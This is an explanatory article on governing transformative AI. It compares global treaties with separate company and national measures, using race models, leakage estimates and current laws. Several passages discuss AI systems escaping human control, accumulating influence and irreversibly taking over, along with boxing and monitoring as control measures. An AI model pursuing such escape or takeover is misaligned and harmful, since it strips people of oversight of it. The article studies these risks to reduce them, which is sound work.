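# Governing transformative AI: one global strategy or many separate measures

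## What counts as a local measure and what counts as a global strategy

The governance of transformative AI consists of the laws, treaties, company rules and technical checks meant to keep very powerful artificial intelligence from harming whole societies. People who work on it disagree about how far these controls must reach. Some think only a single strategy that binds every state and company able to build such AI would work, because one exception could be enough to cause the harm. Others think separate measures by companies, governments and small groups of countries work better, or are all that can be achieved. They disagree partly because "global" can describe where a rule applies, who wrote it or who enforces it.

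### Transformative AI and the harm people expect from it

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy, security or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed, has used the term since 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says most readers underestimate how large a change the term implies. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any brought about by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets a similarly high bar. Even surveillance that permanently strengthened authoritarian governments against dissent would fall far short of it.

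Superintelligence is a stronger notion than transformative AI. It means AI that is far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. AI might be transformative without being superintelligent if, for instance, it did most human work cheaply but no better than people do. Proposals differ in which of the two they are meant to control.

Several of the expected harms would cross borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists misuse of AI for cyberattacks or new biological weapons, wars that start because AI has undermined nuclear deterrence, and extreme concentrations of power built on surveillance and propaganda. The researchers write from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants a halt. They think humanity could probably survive all of these harms,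 but they worry most about AI systems that permanently disempower people.

That last danger is usually called loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, judged on evidence up to December 2025 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in loss of control cases where people deliberately release a highly autonomous system or AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

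How likely any of this is remains a matter of opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. The case for rules that cross borders rests on the simpler point that a pathogen or a runaway system would not stay in the country whose regulator let it through. Some other harms are easier to deal with at home. For example, a government can do a good deal about its own unemployed whatever its neighbours do.

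### Training and compute

Many proposals apply to how developers make AI models. Today's models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Running the finished model is called inference.

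Compute is the computing power used for training and inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few competitors and their hardware is hard to hide.

The link between big training runs and capable models has weakened, though. More of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which reproduces much of an expensive model's ability for little money. A rule that applied only to the largest pre-training runs would not cover these methods.

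### One safe AI, or no dangerous AI anywhere

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sorted safety proposals by their reach. A local solution affects only one AI. Examples are alignment, which gives a system goals that fit human interests, and "boxing", which shuts a system off from the outside world. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They found far more local proposals than global ones. The gap matters because even if a company aligned its own model perfectly, a careless rival's model would be as dangerous as before.

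The global solutions fall into four groups, according to how many AI systems would exist in the end:

- No AI. Governments ban the technology or cut off something it needs. Turchin and his co-authors went through the candidates (supercomputers, programmers, know-how, electricity, internet access) and judged chip factories the rarest, at around 200 worldwide. They added that the world might already own enough chips.
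- One AI. The first superintelligent system prevents the creation of any others. In a milder version an international project builds an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited system that keeps watch over the planet while researchers work on the harder problems.
- A net of AIs. Many systems monitor each other and together outmatch any that goes rogue, roughly as an immune system deals with a tumour.
- Humans inside AI. People become part of the system through brain implants or emulated minds. The technology for emulation is, they concede, still far away.

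A local solution can become global only if some mechanism transfers it to everyone else's AI. Turchin and colleagues describe two such mechanisms. One is an international agreement, and the other is dominance, in which the first AI built on the solution becomes the only global power and its properties determine the outcome for the whole world. Under dominance, an AI built in the United States would have to stop the creation of another in China, which could amount to an act of war, and a government that saw this coming might strike first. An AI Nanny has a related defect, since creating one may require a united world government, which does not exist.

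They also reject the "no AI" group as unethical, because it gives up AI's benefits, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is so intense. They argue that a UN agency able to enforce a ban would effectively be a world government. They prefer local approaches that might spread safely, such as selling AI safety as a service, much as companies sell antivirus software.

The point about enforcement is serious, but the rest of the case against "no AI" is weaker than its confident wording suggests. The same article ranks a world without advanced AI among the acceptable outcomes, and the objection about lost benefits is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop further advances towards superintelligence but leave existing applications in use. None of the four groups is specifically for that kind of proposal, so it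 would be classed as "no AI", the same group as bombing the data centres.

### From AI systems to governments

A local measure is a safeguard that affects only one AI system, company or jurisdiction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes four settings of increasing reach: voluntary action by industry, regulation by one jurisdiction, an agreement between two states, and a treaty with inspectors who can enter every member state.

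At company level, 12 developers published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. At state level, a financial supervisor can set conditions on banks' use of AI. It can act quickly because it already has power over the banks, but it has no power over anyone else. The European Union's AI Act is a measure by a group of states. At global level, there is no binding treaty on frontier training, only drafts such as the one by Scher and colleagues.

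A measure's reach does not depend only on who adopts it. Turchin and colleagues suggest that if the most developed countries all banned self-improving systems, their laws might act as a proxy for a global ban. One country that controls an essential input can change what happens outside its jurisdiction, and a declaration that every government signs may have no effect.

Governance is piecemeal when many actors separately adopt local or partial measures that aren't designed to fit together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) illustrates this well. Almost all twenty jurisdictions cover the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in nearly everything else. A quarter of the instruments govern a single sector, and their duties apply only when that sector's own law is triggered. An AI failure that causes no suspicious transaction,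 data breach or service outage may therefore trigger no duties. Seventeen of the jurisdictions define which models they cover, and fifteen of those rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. The same model could easily fall under one country's rules but not another's.

An integrated global strategy is a common set of limits, checks and consequences meant to apply to every actor able to build dangerous AI. It sets a limit on training, research or capability that nobody may cross. The parties need a way to verify that the others are keeping to the limit, because governments that distrust each other will not hold back on the basis of a promise. Companies do most of the building, so the strategy must also bind them, and their government's signature does not do that until a law or contract passes the duty on. Somebody has to decide when to change the limit and what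 happens to violators. Finally, states need reasons to join and to stay.

These parts depend on one another. A limit cannot be enforced if inspectors cannot measure compliance, and even excellent inspections achieve little if violations have no consequences. A set of measures can therefore cover all five parts well and still not be a strategy, if the chip rules come from one group of countries, the inspections cover another and the penalties apply to a third.

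### Integration without a world regulator

Integration is a separate question from centralisation, though people often take "integrated" to mean "run from one place". Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised, under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is much less so.

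A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions that deal with one issue, with none above the others. It falls between one central body and plain fragmentation. In *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, Orsini traces the idea to the early 2000s, when scholars of environmental politics noticed that subjects such as genetic resources no longer had one institution in charge. Overlap can do damage, and Cihon and colleagues give hydrofluorocarbons as an example. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged their use as a substitute for ozone-destroying chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases that climate policy needed to cut. Resolving the conflict took decades and an amendment.

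Hierarchy is only one way of making limits, checks and consequences fit together. Part of the confusion about this comes from the academic literature. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) describes a continuum from highly fragmented institutions to "fully integrated" ones that impose comprehensive, hierarchical rules. In that sense, an integrated strategy for AI would mean something like a world regulator.

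In aviation, shipping and finance, each state regulates its own firms and an international body checks the state. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) offers three such bodies as models: the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. These bodies monitor whether jurisdictions adopt best-practice rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 proposal for a similar organisation that would certify states while they regulate AI at home. The arrangement could begin with only two states. Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), starts from an agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, which the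 AI blog Planned Obsolescence describes as a form of arms control.

The analogy is limited because a plane crash, though terrible, is local, so aviation can withstand a few states with poor regulators. If a single uncontrolled AI system could do irreversible harm everywhere, finding out a year later that one country's enforcement was lax would be too late. Decentralised regulation of AI would need quicker and more intrusive checks than these bodies carry out, but it would still not need a single regulator for the world.

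A central forum guarantees very little. The United Nations climate convention has nearly universal membership by design, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. The protocol's practical effect was therefore, in Keohane and Victor's words, "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic".

### Whose conduct matters

A strategy that had to bind every programmer on Earth would be hopeless, but the actors who matter most are far fewer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an ongoing survey by a research group that tracks the industry, puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

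Within those countries, the first group is the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and the model divisions of Google and Meta. Some of them depend on other companies for compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also found that frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, which leaves a large stock of chips that now do other work and that a new entrant might rent.

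Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. Nor does this share measure China's weight in any agreement, because distillation and better algorithms can make up for missing hardware at low cost.

According to the trade insurer Atradius, production of the most advanced chips runs through Nvidia in the United States, which leads in design; ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the lithography machines; and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. The narrowest point is late in production, at advanced packaging, the step that joins components into a working AI chip. TSMC controls roughly 90% of this packaging, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the special memory these chips need, according to Global Trade Review's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose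 growing risks to AI supply chain*. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. A restriction would therefore have to cover fewer places than the 200 chip factories that Turchin and colleagues counted.

This gives Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea more influence over frontier AI than their own models would. Other states matter because they host data centres. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not show where the chips are, and a company with headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another, whose government decides whether to admit inspectors. Countries with many skilled researchers matter too, since people can take their know-how across borders more easily than a company can move a data centre.

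This list will probably grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation and methods that spread training across many sites already let groups with fewer resources build powerful systems. As these methods advance, a strategy will have to reach more actors and can rely less on monitoring a few very large data centers.

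## Why measures taken separately may fail

The argument for a global strategy is mostly about what rivals do when somebody else is careful. It has four steps.

1. Harm crosses borders, so a country can suffer from a disaster that a foreign developer causes.
2. Caution costs the cautious. A company that slows down to test its models gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, while everybody shares the extra safety.
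3. Rivals take the ground it gives up. Customers, investors and researchers go to whoever is still moving at full speed.
4. Total risk may therefore not fall, because the dangerous work has only moved to actors or places that the restriction does not reach. This movement is leakage.

Each step has its critics. Some harms stay local, and good defences can contain others, which weakens step 1. Step 2 is weakened because caution sometimes attracts enough recruits and customers, or avoids enough lawsuits, to offset its costs. Step 3 fails if the rivals are already going as fast as they can, or if they depend on the leader for ideas and slow down when it does. Step 4 is the most open to challenge, because partial leakage still leaves a net gain. Even someone who accepts the first three steps therefore needs to estimate the amount of leakage before concluding that separate measures fail.

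### Temptation and assurance

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

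The lone racer's payoff might fall from 4 to 2 because its haste risks a disaster that would hit it too, or because a court would make it pay for the damage. A would then prefer to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) but would still prefer to race if B races (1 against 0), so mutual restraint and mutual racing would both be stable. Each side would need assurance that the other will restrain, whereas before it was tempted to race even against a rival that restrained. If A believes that B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A restrains when p is above one half.

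If the problem is temptation, somebody has to change the payoffs with penalties or rewards, whereas in an assurance problem, good information about the other side may be enough. People who disagree about how strict a global strategy must be often disagree, without realizing it, about which of these problems developers and governments face.

The answer can depend on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller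 rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard of racing, roughly the constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. Either would do better by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from them alone. This is the assurance problem again.
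- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and restraint still is.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two, and both firms would be better off if both held back. Yet a leader whose rival always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by trying a slowdown first. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the race going.

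So self-interest can produce restraint without any government, and this is a real objection to the claim that only a binding global rule would work. But the result assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Real developers disagree about it enormously, and a firm that thinks the danger is slight will race whatever its rival believes. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide a new model for a while before deploying it, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of hazard, restraint can then survive only if firms can't hide their models for long.

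*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by it, because the winner takes nearly everything. But it also argues that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment. A national court could impose such liability, at least on companies within its jurisdiction.

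### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety the winner of an AI race would keep. Their model has few moving parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
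- A large μ means that skill mostly decides the race. With a small μ, a team can win by cutting corners.
- Enmity, e, also runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. At full enmity, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a small amount d. The cut raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and its own victory is worth es more to it than a rival's, so it gains esd/μ. But the cut also makes its AI less safe in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses d/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(ne), where the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne). If μ/(ne) is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

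With μ = 1 and full enmity, the danger is 50% for two teams and 75% for four. Halving the enmity between two teams (e = 0.5) raises s to 1 and eliminates the danger. *Racing to the precipice* reports that extra teams and extra enmity matter most when risk-taking counts for more than skill.

Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), so less capable teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team. A leader with a close rival therefore chooses very little safety. In the two-team example with full enmity, either kind of knowledge raises the average danger from 50% to 67%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour among human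 participants, with falling behind leading them to develop unsafely.

This apparent case against transparency conflicts with the finding that secrecy makes restraint harder, but the models differ in timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other later, and the prospect of a response discourages them from abandoning restraint. Publishing everyone's position may therefore do harm unless somebody can respond later to what it reveals.

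The model also supports partial measures more than its reputation suggests. The best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two, so adding a third team slightly reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability, skill matters little, and enmity is below one seventh. Enmity depends on how bad it is for a team to lose, which companies can change among themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study one way of doing so, in which developers commit in advance to give away much of any enormous profits.

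### When one developer is enough

An unsafe system can be released even if no developer is trying to get ahead of the others. Suppose ten well-meaning developers have each built a similar system that is not safe to release. If each has only a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

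When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member makes the decision, and that member is probably mistaken. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous system safe. If any one of them could release it, the chance of a wrong release would be 65%, but if a release needed six votes, the chance would drop to about 1 in 7,000. This calculation overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes independent errors, while real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Vetoes create the reverse problem. If any one of the ten could veto a release, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe system dangerous, the group would block 65% of the safe ones.

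A related idea from economics is the weakest-link public good, whose level for everyone is set by the smallest contribution. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated it with a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the height of the lowest section determines how well the whole island is protected, and raising a higher section adds no protection.

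If AI safety depended only on the least careful company, every policy should target that company, and the most careful ones would be wasting their effort. Containing dangerous systems is close to this case, since the worst-guarded data centre matters most. Alignment research is nearly the opposite, since anyone willing can use the best method discovered. Most of the risk lies between these two cases, because making one more developer safe removes one source of danger and leaves the others.

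### How much leakage it takes

If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18.3%. If eight of them become perfectly safe and nothing else changes, it falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, about 4%. Separate measures would then have removed nearly four fifths of the risk, even though two developers took no part.

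If the two holdouts respond by racing, and the risk from each rises to 10%, the total is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%, slightly higher than before anyone became careful. The case for a global strategy therefore depends on a large amount of leakage. The risk from each holdout would have to reach about 9.6% to cancel the gain. If each rose only to 5%, the total would be just under 10%, about half the original risk.

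Such a jump is possible, because eight cautious companies might release chips, researchers and customers that the other two could take on. Even without any leakage, one could argue for a global strategy on the grounds that a 4% risk is too high. If the 2% is an annual figure, two unreformed developers produce a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. That argument depends on how much risk people will tolerate, and Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

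In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model to estimate how three rival labs would respond during the "takeoff period", the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab destroys the prospects of all three.

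A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule sets the same pace for every lab, no lab can overtake another, and the threshold falls to r, or 0.25%. The common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

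If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a common rule achieves. Gan takes this as evidence that one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule. That is true, but it is less damning to separate measures than it sounds, because only one lab in three adopted the slower pace. The example shows that the other two labs remain dangerous, but it contains no leakage, since they slowed down too.

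Leakage in the strict sense, where rivals speed up because one lab slows, can appear in the same model under other conditions. If N labs start out level and one slows slightly, its rivals speed up when the prize is less than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps without it. The multiple is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so leakage is more likely when there are more labs. The absolute numbers deserve little weight, because the 18 months and the 75% come from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted κ so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research.

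### What restraint by one party buys

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

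A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated the delay's effect using its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Both assessments can be right. The company may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, while the world gains a few days because Anthropic's other research continued and the delay applied to nobody else. The estimate also leaves out better security for the weights, which could matter more than the delay itself.

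Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both periods with the AI Futures Project's model. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table compares these estimates with those for whole countries, including the ones in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

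| Restraint | Estimated effect | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence comes 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
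| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence comes 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| The United States pauses alone | The nearest Chinese company catches up in about 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| The United States halts alone | China catches up in about a year | AI Futures Project |
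| The United States and China halt, without enforcement elsewhere | The next closest developer catches up, probably in a couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
| An international agreement | Years, potentially decades | AI Futures Project |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The figures for companies and waiting periods show how much later a milestone arrives. The figures for the one- and two-country halts show how long it takes somebody else to reach today's frontier, and further progress would take longer. All the figures are judgments or come from a model with many uncertain inputs, but the differences between them are large enough to matter. A company acting alone delays progress by days, and a country acting alone delays it by months. Only an agreement with wide reach might provide the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment may need.

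The two estimates for an American halt assume similar American leads in raw capability, six months in one and four to eight months in the AI Futures Project's. They differ because the AI Futures Project argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the United States stopped, its rivals would have less to copy. On this view, rivals would take only some of the ground that a leader gives up, so there would be less leakage, and step 3 of the argument would be only partly true.

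### What a leader can do alone

Even a short lead is useful. A country that is a year ahead can slow down during the most dangerous stretch and still finish first. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, that chance might fall to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. Few global proposals could offer a 35-percentage-point reduction without another country's agreement, but the remaining 40% risk is still appalling.

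Going slower might even lengthen America's lead over China. American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined foreign government, so if they sprint to superhuman AI, China could steal it almost at once. A leader that improved its security first would keep more of its lead. How long a lead is needed depends on how much work it takes to reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows.

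A company can hardly use its lead in this way if its domestic rivals are a few months behind. The reply therefore supports national regulation much more than voluntary restraint by one company. A lead can also be used this way only once, and if China responded by speeding up, the United States would have to speed up again.

Rules can also spread across borders. When a large market sets a standard, foreign companies must meet it to sell there, and many find it cheaper to build one product for the whole world. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on product standards. It should work reasonably well for safeguards built into a model that a company sells. It has much less effect on training and internal use, where a developer can take the greatest risks before selling anything, and none on a state project that has no customers.

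Safety methods spread more easily, because a company that publishes one loses little when a rival adopts it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which companies can adopt each other's published techniques and responsible practices attract good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, and it counts against step 2 because it makes caution an advantage in hiring.

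Shared methods may also tempt developers to go faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs raise their research spending, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gained and leaves about two thirds of the benefit. Forcing labs to put more compute into safety is much less effective in the same model. When every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk under racing falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 (the US government uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI) can lower risk through its audits but will not slow the race, because it lets each company set its own speed.

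Amodei admits that a company does more to raise other companies' standards if it leads the field, but that staying ahead also speeds up the field. None of the models above quantifies this trade-off.

### Three strategies and two unknowns

The value of a lead, and of everything else a single party can do, depends on how hard alignment turns out to be and how much time is left. The same two unknowns help to sort three broad strategies:

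- **Cooperative development.** Governments regulate developers at home and coordinate abroad, so that trustworthy developers stay ahead and can spread defensive AI widely.
- **Strategic advantage.** The United States or an allied coalition speeds up, perhaps by nationalising its companies, and uses its dominance to keep dangerous AI from anyone else.
- **Global moratorium.** States stop development above some level of capability until researchers know how to make it safe.

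If all three were feasible and equally attractive to begin with, the choice would look roughly like this. Time here means the years until AI can fully replace a remote worker.

| Time left | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
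| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Cooperative development needs time, because laws and international norms form slowly. If decades are available, it is the best strategy even if alignment is very hard, since researchers may still solve the problem and people can use the safer applications in the meantime. When time is short, the incentive to race is too strong for cooperation to hold. Pursuing strategic advantage makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. If time is short and alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins, and a halt is the only option left. If only a year or so is available, a halt is the better choice even if alignment is fairly easy, because societies would have no time to prepare for misuse or upheaval.

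Many forecasters currently consider the top row of the table the relevant one. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, a milestone on the way to the one in the table. Cooperative development, the most familiar and politically easiest strategy, does not appear in that row, and the column determines which of the other two strategies applies. This explains much of the disagreement between people who broadly agree about the dangers. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and want a halt that covers every country.

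The table leaves out how easily each strategy can fail and how easily governments can later switch to another. A moratorium is the hardest to bring about. Strategic advantage concentrates enormous power in one project, with no protection if that project's AI is misaligned or its leaders are corrupt. It is also the hardest to leave, because rivals have good reason to distrust an offer of cooperation from a country that has spent years racing them. Governments can turn cooperative development into a moratorium by gradually tightening its limits. Moving from a moratorium to cooperative development is riskier if chip production continued during the halt, because developers would then have years of unused computing power available when it ended.

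## The case for many separate measures

Governments have so far dealt with AI mostly through separate measures. Some people defend this approach as the most that rival states will agree to. Others argue that it would be better than a single strategy even if states could agree on one, because many institutions can try different approaches, keep working if one of them fails, and start sooner than a world body could. Both arguments depend on what the measures are and whom they cover.

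### Laws that bind companies

The European Union's AI Act probably has the widest reach of any AI law. It applies to any company, including American and Chinese ones, that puts an AI system or model on the European market. It grades systems by the risk of their use, and general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, by their capability. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

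| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026, and transparency duties for some older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists |
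| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the last two dates, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, but someone who thought them too lenient could make the same complaint about the delay.

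The delay matters less for transformative AI because the postponed rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. However, as of October 2026 the European Commission had not requested standards for these models. It refers companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

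The Act's larger omissions are deliberate. It exempts military and national-security systems and barely covers research and testing before a model reaches the market.

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers come from individual states, while the federal government relies on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties do not limit how capable a model a developer can train.

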